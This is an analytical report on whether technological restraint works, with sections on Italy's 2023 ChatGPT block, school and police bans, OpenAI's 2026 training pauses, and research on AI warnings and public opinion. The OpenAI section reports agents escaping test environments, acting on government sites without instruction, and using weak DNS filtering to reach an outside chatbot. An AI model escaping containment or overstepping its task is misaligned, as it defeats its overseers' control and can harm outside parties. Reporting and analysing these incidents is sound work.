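Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has made the fullest attempt to show that technological restraint is more common than people think. He defines restraint more narrowly than a pause, as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development or at least from use. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built many strategically promising technologies, even when many at the time thought them inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

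Maas's list shows that people don't always build whatever they can. It cannot show how often restraint works, because Maas looked for cases of restraint and did not count the technologies that people pursued anyway. 160 successes would be half of 320 chances to hold back, but only 1% of 16,000. The list may also undercount restraint, because a technology that scientists quietly decided not to pursue may leave no record.

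The research group AI Impacts tries to be stricter about motive. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes a category for cases where someone had a strong incentive to go ahead but held back out of concern for others, such as distant people who would bear the risk. According to its *Resisted technological temptations project*, the group still found its candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing.

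It is difficult to tell whether a technology was abandoned because people resisted it or because it was unprofitable. Early electric cars lost to petrol ones largely because their batteries were poor, so they should not count as a case of restraint. Nuclear power, one of three cases that AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on, is harder to classify. Reactors became too expensive for many utilities, partly because public fear led to safety rules that added to the cost.

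Geoengineering, another of the three, means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that the benefits the world has forgone would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But those benefits would be spread across everyone on Earth, and no company could charge for them. A firm that trains a better AI model can charge for it the same week, so geoengineering is a weak guide to whether AI companies would hold back.

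The scores in the table have a related weakness, because anyone who assigns them already knows how each case ended. In hindsight, CFCs had good substitutes, but in the mid-1980s the industry said they did not.

### How frontier AI compares

The factor most favorable to restricting frontier AI is its small number of producers. A regulator would have about as many firms to watch as the Montreal Protocol's negotiators did. This advantage will shrink as more efficient algorithms let more firms build frontier models.

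A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a chemical plant, but research on algorithms is easier to conceal, more like home brewing. AI also has no equivalent of the air sampling that let scientists discover illegal CFC production without entering a factory.

Whether AI has good substitutes depends on what the law forbids. A ban on superintelligence alone would let people keep using today's models for most of what they now do, and would deny them only something they have never had. That would be politically much easier than Prohibition, which closed saloons that people already visited. A law that also covered models on sale, as the Sanders-Casar bill probably would, would be far more like Prohibition. But a weaker model may be no substitute for a government that fears a rival's superintelligence.

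Demand is the factor least favorable to restricting frontier AI. Cloning never had a large industry behind it, whereas investors and armies want AI. CFCs were banned despite strong demand, but DuPont could sell the replacement chemicals. AI companies would need a comparable way to make money from complying.

Support for a slowdown has grown among AI practitioners since 2023, as the Pacing the Frontier petition shows. Berg and his colleagues postponed their own experiments before any government asked them to. But most of the petition's signatories are still training models, and they are asking for a slowdown that would also bind their competitors.

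The historical record is also better for short halts than for long ones, partly because the risk of a violation accumulates over time. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance each year that someone breaks a ban and succeeds in building what it forbids. A two-year halt would then have a 90% chance of holding, and a 20-year halt a 36% chance. Cutting the yearly risk to 1% would raise the 20-year figure to 82%.

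Society could absorb a breach of the bans on most earlier technologies. The CFC-11 that escaped from China did limited damage to the ozone layer, and He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk. A ban on some harmful use of AI could likewise be worthwhile even if a fair number of people broke it. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, a ban on building it would have to work better than the ban on CFCs did.

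## What happened when AI systems were banned or paused

There is much less evidence on bans and pauses of AI than on those of older technologies. One country blocked a chatbot for four weeks, some schools and police forces gave up particular tools, and OpenAI has twice stopped part of its training. The chatbot and school bans date from early 2023, when ChatGPT was only months old and far fewer people depended on it, so they are a poor guide to how much disruption a ban would cause today.

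### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and that the company told people too little about what it did with the data. OpenAI cut off Italian users on 31 March and restored their access on 28 April.

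Italy's order blocking ChatGPT came as a surprise, and people in neighbouring countries could still use it, so economists could treat the block as a natural experiment. They measured how Italians' work changed and subtracted the change in other countries over the same days.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban. Output here means the chance that a programmer released a version of some software on a given day, which was only about 2.4% to begin with. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity did not clearly change. The effect was gone after two days.

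A year later the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which no longer found a fall in overall output. Programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), but the less experienced ones briefly did more work, and project owners accepted more of their edits. The economists suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down because beginners are worse at spotting them.

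Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for the whole block and found the opposite for beginners.

| Study | Programmers | Period | Overall result | Less experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before and after | Chance of a software release halved, total activity unchanged | No clear effect on newer accounts |
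| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and after | No change in output, fewer issues closed | Slightly more output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues explain the conflict by arguing that a few days are too short to show how a tool affects a software project. That can't be the whole explanation, because their overall result was much the same when they looked only at the first week of the block. The studies also define beginners differently, as the newer half of accounts in the 2024 paper and the newest quarter in *Beyond Code*.

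The longer study probably gives the better estimate of the average effect, which was modest. Italian programmers made about six contributions a week, so a 6.4% fall means roughly one and a half fewer over the four weeks. Allowing for statistical error, the fall could have been between about 2% and 10%. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool built for writing code, stayed available throughout.

Some Italians also got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google's index of searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of a hard-to-detect route into Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, was about 9% higher that week. These figures show interest in evasion, but not how many people went back to ChatGPT. All the measured effects are therefore those of a block that some people evaded, and a tighter one might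 have caused more disruption.

### Share prices and financial forecasts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. In the industries most exposed to ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, Italian shares did about 9% worse than expected from the comparison. Small and young firms also did worse than large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no clear reaction.

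A 9% loss is implausibly large for a month without a chatbot. If a firm's profits fell by a tenth for one month, it would lose less than 1% of that year's profits, and much less of its total value. The shares also did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT came back. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block may have damaged investors' confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. If so, the 9% loss mostly reflects investors' fear of further bans.

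Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because they compared Italian and foreign analysts who covered the same firms. During the block, analysts based in Italy were 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts did use AI less. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, as tends to happen when traders have less information. A block may be harder for office workers to evade than for people at home, because many employers forbid VPNs on their networks.

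### What OpenAI had to change

On 11 April the Italian regulator, the Garante, set out conditions for ChatGPT's return. It wanted a notice explaining how the service processes personal data and what rights people have, placed where they would read it before signing up. The Garante was using the restriction to obtain this disclosure, whereas groups such as ControlAI raise awareness because they want AI restricted.

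By the time access resumed, OpenAI had made most of its changes on paper and in the settings menu:

- It published a page for users, and for people whose data might be in the training material, on what personal information it uses to train ChatGPT, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023).
- European users could stop OpenAI from training on their conversations.
- Europeans could fill in a form to object to the use of their personal data, though ThePrint reported that it asked for detailed personal information and evidence, including relevant prompts.
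- Italian users had to confirm that they were over 13 and, if they were under 18, that a parent had agreed.

The regulator had originally asked new users to declare that they were over 18. The site relied on users to report their own ages. Lewis Silkin noted that OpenAI last revised its privacy notice the day before the block ended.

The block got results quickly because a single company could meet the demands and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. It did much less to settle whether OpenAI could lawfully train on people's data at all. In November 2024 the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over that question and partly because, the regulator said, OpenAI had never run the publicity campaign ordered in April 2023. Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because Ireland's regulator should have taken over the case once OpenAI had established an Irish office.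 Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine against generative AI in Europe and none that survived.

*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* criticises the block because the regulator did not account for what is distinctive about generative models. For example, OpenAI could not simply correct a false statement about a person, as it could correct a database entry, so it told people to ask for deletion instead. The criticism is fair for the demand to correct false statements, but a clearer privacy notice required no technical breakthrough.

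### Bans in schools and universities

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school computers and networks in January 2023, citing worries about learning and the accuracy of its answers. In May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy, writing that it did not account for how the technology could help students and teachers. The University of Hong Kong banned ChatGPT in coursework in February 2023 but was offering it to staff and students by autumn.

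New York's block on ChatGPT covered only the schools' own equipment, so pupils with phones could still use it. Nobody seems to have measured whether pupils used ChatGPT less, or learned more, during the block.

A randomised trial in Turkey comes closer to testing how a ban might affect learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) divided nearly a thousand high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group had no AI, another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the group without AI, and the hints group scored 127% higher. All the students then sat an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the hints group scored about the same as that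 group.

Withholding the ordinary chatbot and redesigning it therefore both helped students learn, so the trial is better evidence for rules about how students practise than for keeping AI out of schools. A real ban would also have a smaller effect, because the researchers controlled what students used in class, while a school cannot control what they use at home.

### Police and facial recognition

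In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. Police in some of these cities asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had requested at least five searches from outside agencies since the ban, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 from a neighbouring department.

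The evasion was larger in New Orleans, which loosened its ban in 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. The Post found in 2025 that officers had received live alerts for about two years from a private network of cameras that scanned faces on the street. The city's rules did not allow that kind of general surveillance.

The San Francisco and Austin figures count only searches that left a record, so the totals may be higher. Even so, police departments with their own systems can run hundreds of searches a year, so these bans probably stopped most of the searches officers would otherwise have done. The bans failed where another organisation had the technology and nobody routinely checked who was asking for it. Journalists found the breaches through records requests and interviews, in some cases years later.

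### OpenAI's two pauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some frontier training over safety in 2026, and OpenAI announced two pauses. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this pause to July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI announced it in August.

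The problem recurred on 20 September, about a month after that announcement, when another agent got out of a training environment. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

The public learned of this second pause only on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government websites during the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Condon's headline connects the pause with these incidents, but OpenAI attributed it to the later escape.

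北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the agent, whose task was to find information, tried a built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to contact an outside public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. In July the company had taken nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped.

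Faster detection is an improvement, although the September escape was also less serious. The agent's behaviour is less reassuring, because the training already penalised such escapes. OpenAI added blocks at two layers of its defences, abandoned the affected training run, and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

In November, OpenAI described further changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), some of which may have come after training resumed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

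These are substantial changes for an 11-day pause, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition no outsider could hold it to. It also told the public to expect more pauses as new problems appear.

Customers noticed little change. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running during the September pause. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first halt.

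OpenAI's halts do not seem to have led its rivals to stop. Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers into safety and reliability teams, freeze some of its training environments and pause non-essential training, according to 北京商报, but the newspaper presents this as a response to Anthropic's own failures. A review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs had found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. OpenAI's halts also did not persuade the American government to require a halt. President Trump said that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

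Employees who signed Pacing the Frontier say that competition stops any one company from slowing alone. OpenAI has shown that a company can pause alone for a few days after an embarrassing accident, when it has a specific fault to repair. However, its two pauses total less than four weeks, and the 2023 pause letter asked for six months.

### Why a long halt would be different

Short halts have worked best when one company could carry them out and somebody had specified what needed fixing. Italy's regulator asked for a notice and got one within weeks. New York's schools never specified what would show that their ban had achieved its purpose, and they lifted it after four months.

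A long halt would change people's expectations. Bertomeu and colleagues note that in April 2023 people widely expected ChatGPT to return to Italy. A firm that expects a tool back within weeks can wait, but one that faces years without it will retrain staff, buy something else or move the work abroad. Four weeks of data are not enough to tell whether the cost of a longer halt would fall as people adapted or rise as postponed work became lost work.

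Italy also took a working product away from its users, so the Italian estimates are weak evidence of how much harm a worldwide halt on frontier training would do if existing products stayed on sale. Such a halt might also be harder to evade than Italy's ban, because a VPN can't hide a large data centre.

OpenAI's pauses hardly tested whether competitors would hold back, because a rival gains little from 11 extra days of training. The reward for cheating during a longer pause would be much larger.

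Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January is longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but it involves only one company and one stage of training. A six-month halt to the same work by several competing companies, checked by outsiders, would be far more informative than these pauses.

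## What warnings do to public understanding of AI

Campaigners who warn about AI usually hope that people will understand it better, but researchers have mostly measured whether people worry more. Greater worry does not necessarily mean better understanding. Someone may worry because they wrongly believe that ChatGPT already runs the power grid, and an engineer who knows exactly how companies train their models may not worry at all.

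Researchers need questions with agreed answers to test whether people are informed. Many questions about recent events and laws have them. For example, nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not passed. There is much less agreement about the danger itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts in a survey to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One complained that people rule it out as impossible. Another answered, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" If a warning made someone take extinction more seriously, the first expert would therefore think it had corrected a mistake, while the second would think it had created one.

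### The trend in American opinion

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup did not test what they knew, and they may feel more knowledgeable just because they hear about AI every day.

They have also become more negative, though the size of the change depends on the starting year and the question. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how many people are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

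| Year | More harm than good (Gallup) | Same, ages 18–29 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Same, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 37% | 31% |
| 2022 | – | – | 38% | 29% |
| 2023 | 40% | 30% | 52% | 42% |
| 2024 | – | 27% | 51% | 39% |
| 2025 | 31% | 36% | 50% | 47% |
| 2026 | 39% | 47% | 52% | 55% |

Gallup's figure has risen eight points since 2025, returning to about where it was in 2023. Pew's has barely changed in three years, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points, from 59% to 47%, among those aged 50 to 64.

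People mostly fear for jobs and human abilities. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for their thinking. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that people also worry that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. This worry is closer to what campaigners such as ControlAI warn about.

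People are more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026), 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Among people over 65, 29% were not sure how AI would affect them, compared with 12% of those under 30.

Gallup's questions about what AI can do come closer to measuring understanding. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does these things about as well as people, not better. AI improved at all three over those years, so opinion at least moved in the right direction.

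### Why the polls do not show what warnings did

The large jump in Pew's results came between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the pause letter and the extinction statement followed the next spring. An annual poll cannot separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT itself.

Warnings multiplied over the next three years. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Pew's overall figure stayed within two points of its 2023 level, while Gallup's fell by nine points before rising again. These results give little support to the claim that the campaigns transformed public opinion. But people may also have been growing more comfortable with AI as it became familiar, and the warnings may have kept worry from falling further. The polls can't show whether the warnings had little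 effect or offset this growing comfort, because they have no comparison group of Americans who never heard a warning.

Young adults have reasons to worry about AI besides public warnings. Most of them use chatbots, and many are looking for their first proper job. The share of them who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Both headlines and unanswered job applications may have contributed to that rise. Worry could also lead to more warnings, since editors print more stories about a danger that readers already fear.

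Pew finished its latest survey on 28 June, more than two weeks before the public learned of the Hugging Face breach, so its 2026 figure does not measure the summer's alarm. In *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that an index of feeling about AI, based on more than 7,300 adults, stood at 42 out of 100 in October. That is slightly negative, but a single reading after the breach cannot show how opinion had changed.

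### What insiders expect and the public does not

A campaigner might suppose that people would be more alarmed if they knew what AI developers know. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think that by then AI could handle four fifths or more of the work they do now.

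The Korean forum summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) covers 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff surveyed in August. It says the two groups have similar views of what AI can do now. They disagree about the future, where nobody yet knows the right answers. Anthropic's staff work with the newest models, which gives them an advantage in forecasting. But people who expect slow progress are less likely to join such a company, and those who join have a stake in its success.

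The Anthropic staff were also more likely to report large time savings from AI. Among them, 59% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. So a customer service worker and an Anthropic engineer could reasonably give different weight to the same warning about rapid progress.

Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The survey was taken only once, so it cannot show that the first belief causes the second. If the first does cause the second, a warning could make people fear for jobs in general without discussing economics, just by convincing them that AI could do their own.

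### Extinction stories and present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget the damage AI does today. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, choosing at random who would see a warning so that they could measure its effect.

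One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

The extinction stories worked as warnings, raising people's average rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about as much if one reader in four raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs.

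Warnings about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, where these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests Hoes and Gilardi ran. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

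In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as support for the claim in its title. That goes a little too far, because concern about present harms rose no more consistently than it fell. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions right after people had read a handful of headlines, so their study could not show what years of such coverage might do.

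### What a frightening article changes

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 97 people for their views before and after reading excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks. One passage warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe.

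The articles made people's general view of AI more negative, but some of their other views hardly changed. They blamed users and developers for AI's harms about as much as before, and expected AI to replace about as much human work. The evidence was too weak to show whether the articles changed their views on the risk of people losing control of AI, which is the subject of many such warnings.

The loss of faith in testing is harder to judge, because the opinion scale can't distinguish readers who think tests cannot guarantee safety from readers who think testing is pointless. After the escapes at OpenAI, the first group is arguably better informed than readers who trust the tests. The second group is wrong, since testing is how developers find many of the faults they fix.

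### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on his and Yudkowsky's book. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

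The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The median is the answer of the person in the middle, and people chose from bands that were mostly about 20 points wide, so a few people changing band can move the median by 20 points.

People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it.

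| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' fall comes from two people, so it means very little. The newcomers' rise is better supported, but there was no control group. Someone who has just listened to an author for an hour may also feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they were not persuaded.

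The audience was also unusually worried about AI before Soares spoke. Its starting estimate was 50% if companies go ahead unimpeded, while the median AI researcher gave 5% in a 2023 survey that asked a similar question without that condition. 93% of the audience already agreed with the 2023 statement that extinction risk should be a global priority. The study is therefore a poor guide to how a sceptical audience would react.

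People left more confident as well as more worried. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people updated their beliefs and felt clearer. But a one-sided or mistaken talk could also make newcomers more confident, so their confidence isn't evidence that they learned anything true.

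### Stories about the reader's own life

Many people accept that a danger exists but feel that it has nothing to do with them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI system that helps people write a story about how a risk would affect their own lives. The system asks about the person's circumstances, drafts an opening, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In one scenario, the participant waits 14 months to see a specialist because the government has cut training grants for doctors.

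One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the other, with 894, was about cyberattacks on satellites. Neither was about the dangers of AI. Some people wrote their own story with the system, some read a story by an expert, and some used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. This means the average person who wrote a story felt closer to the risks than about 64% of those who read the expert's. Writing also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, but raised support for science funding by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from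 zero.

Ashkinaze and colleagues expected this difference because science funding is more politically divisive than satellite security. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. An AI campaign using the method might therefore have worked best a few years ago, before most people had an opinion. It could still work for a little-known danger, such as an AI agent that attacks the hospital where the reader has an appointment.

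A vivid story also contains no information about how likely the event is. The same system could make an imaginary danger feel close, and nothing in these experiments suggests that participants would notice. The system looks promising as a way to make people care about a real risk, but it would need to include some plain facts to inform them.

### Testing what people learn

Hoes and Gilardi, Kestin and Soares, and Hou and colleagues all report changes in what people think of AI's dangers, not in what they know about AI. Hou and colleagues gave participants a nine-question reading test, but used it to exclude anyone who got fewer than seven right. The test checked whether participants had read the articles, not whether they knew more about AI than before.

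People may learn something different from a call for a ban than from a warning. Those who hear that thousands of people want to prohibit superintelligence learn that many people are worried, but they may also wrongly conclude that superintelligence already exists or that the signatories want to take away their chatbots. A slogan also leaves out the differences between the proposals.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, give a reason to expect this kind of loss. They conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts. They found that people cope with so much information about AI by relying on simple frames, such as whether to slow down or speed up, which makes nuanced positions hard to promote. If professionals need such shortcuts, a voter who sees one post about a ban will probably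 take it as a call to slow down and remember little else.

An experiment could separate the effects of warnings from those of calls for a ban. Researchers would randomly give people a warning, a call for a ban, both or neither. Two weeks later, they would ask the usual questions about worry and ten factual questions, such as whether superintelligence exists yet, whether the proposed ban covers products on sale, and what chance of catastrophe the median AI researcher gave in 2023. If scores typically varied by about two questions between people, around 250 people in each group, or about 1,000 in total, would be enough to detect a difference of half a question. Hoes and Gilardi recruited ten times as many.

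Suppose people who read the warning became more worried and also guessed that the median researcher had said 40%, when the correct figure is 5%. The campaign would have raised concern partly by misleading them. If they became more worried and got the figure right, their worry would be much harder to dismiss as panic.

### Whether warnings distract institutions

Critics of extinction warnings can accept Hoes and Gilardi's result and still object that legislatures, funders and newspapers have limited time. Bender and Hanna argued for concentrating on present harms in Scientific American in 2023. A Nature editorial that year, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In their research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) think the claim that warnings distract from present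 harms has been weakened for individuals but is still open for political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the charge into its separate claims. On their reconstruction, talk of extinction:

- increases hype and investment;
- lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
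- helps companies steer public attention to the future;
- leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

They find little support for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy on tobacco and energy, usually by downplaying risks. In 2024, Governor Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

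One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has spent years publicising extinction risk. The paper's evidence about legislation is also thin, because a few bills in one state cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. California has since passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risks, and rules for companion chatbots, so one legislature can at least address both subjects. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-off in practice. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data would do little to prevent a loss of control.

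A fair test would count resources that institutions cannot use for two purposes at once, such as committee hearings, research grants and regulators' staff. Researchers could then compare legislatures that heard a lot about extinction with similar ones that did not. ControlAI's briefings would suit this well if the group randomly selected some of the politicians it approached.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype", a definition quoted in the blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. In Vinsel's account, a company announces that its product will transform society, and the critic accepts this but predicts harms instead of benefits, so both spread the idea that the product is enormously powerful. Vice's *Big Tech Wants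 You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to warnings about extinction.

The experiments support part of this. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction stories made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, so a warning does advertise power. But it may not help to sell anything, since Hou and colleagues' readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. Investors or generals might react differently from the public, and neither experiment set out to recruit them.

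The charge also depends on whether the claim is exaggerated. Vinsel's examples from 2021 included blockchain and the sharing economy, whose promoters promised far more than they delivered, and critics who believed those promises wasted their effort. His term fits poorly when a warning about AI describes a real ability rather than an imaginary one. Since July, nobody has had to rely on a company's word to know that AI agents can break into other firms.

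According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also objected in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often go on to study the newest gadgets, which few people use and which have hurt nobody yet. That is a reasonable criticism of a researcher who says she cares most about present suffering, but it doesn't apply to someone who warns about superintelligence on the grounds that the worst harm would come too suddenly to study afterwards.

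### Whether fear makes people give up

Nat Kendall-Taylor heads the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people understand social issues and has researched opinion on AI since 2022. Kendall-Taylor (2026) writes in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that people think about AI in two main ways, as a coming utopia or an unavoidable apocalypse, and that both make its course seem inevitable. People who believe nothing can stop AI will see no point in trying to regulate it.

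He blames supporters of regulation for encouraging this attitude. One of his examples is Senator Chris Van Hollen, who said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. Kendall-Taylor recommends explaining that people make AI products, that those people and their data have biases, and that the public and its representatives have the power to restrain the companies.

His article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes or effects. But researchers have extensively studied fear appeals, which are messages meant to change people's behavior by frightening them. Most of this research concerns health. In a widely used model that the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people respond to a frightening message by considering whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they could do it. They tend to act if they think both are true, and otherwise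 deal with the fear itself, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

In their 2015 review *Appealing to Fear*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals, with about 27,000 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when they included advice on what to do, and the review found no circumstances in which they backfired. This counts against the idea that frightening people usually paralyses them.

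But while a smoker can quit, people can't protect themselves from superintelligence by changing their habits. They can only write to a politician, vote or join a campaign, and hope that enough others do the same.

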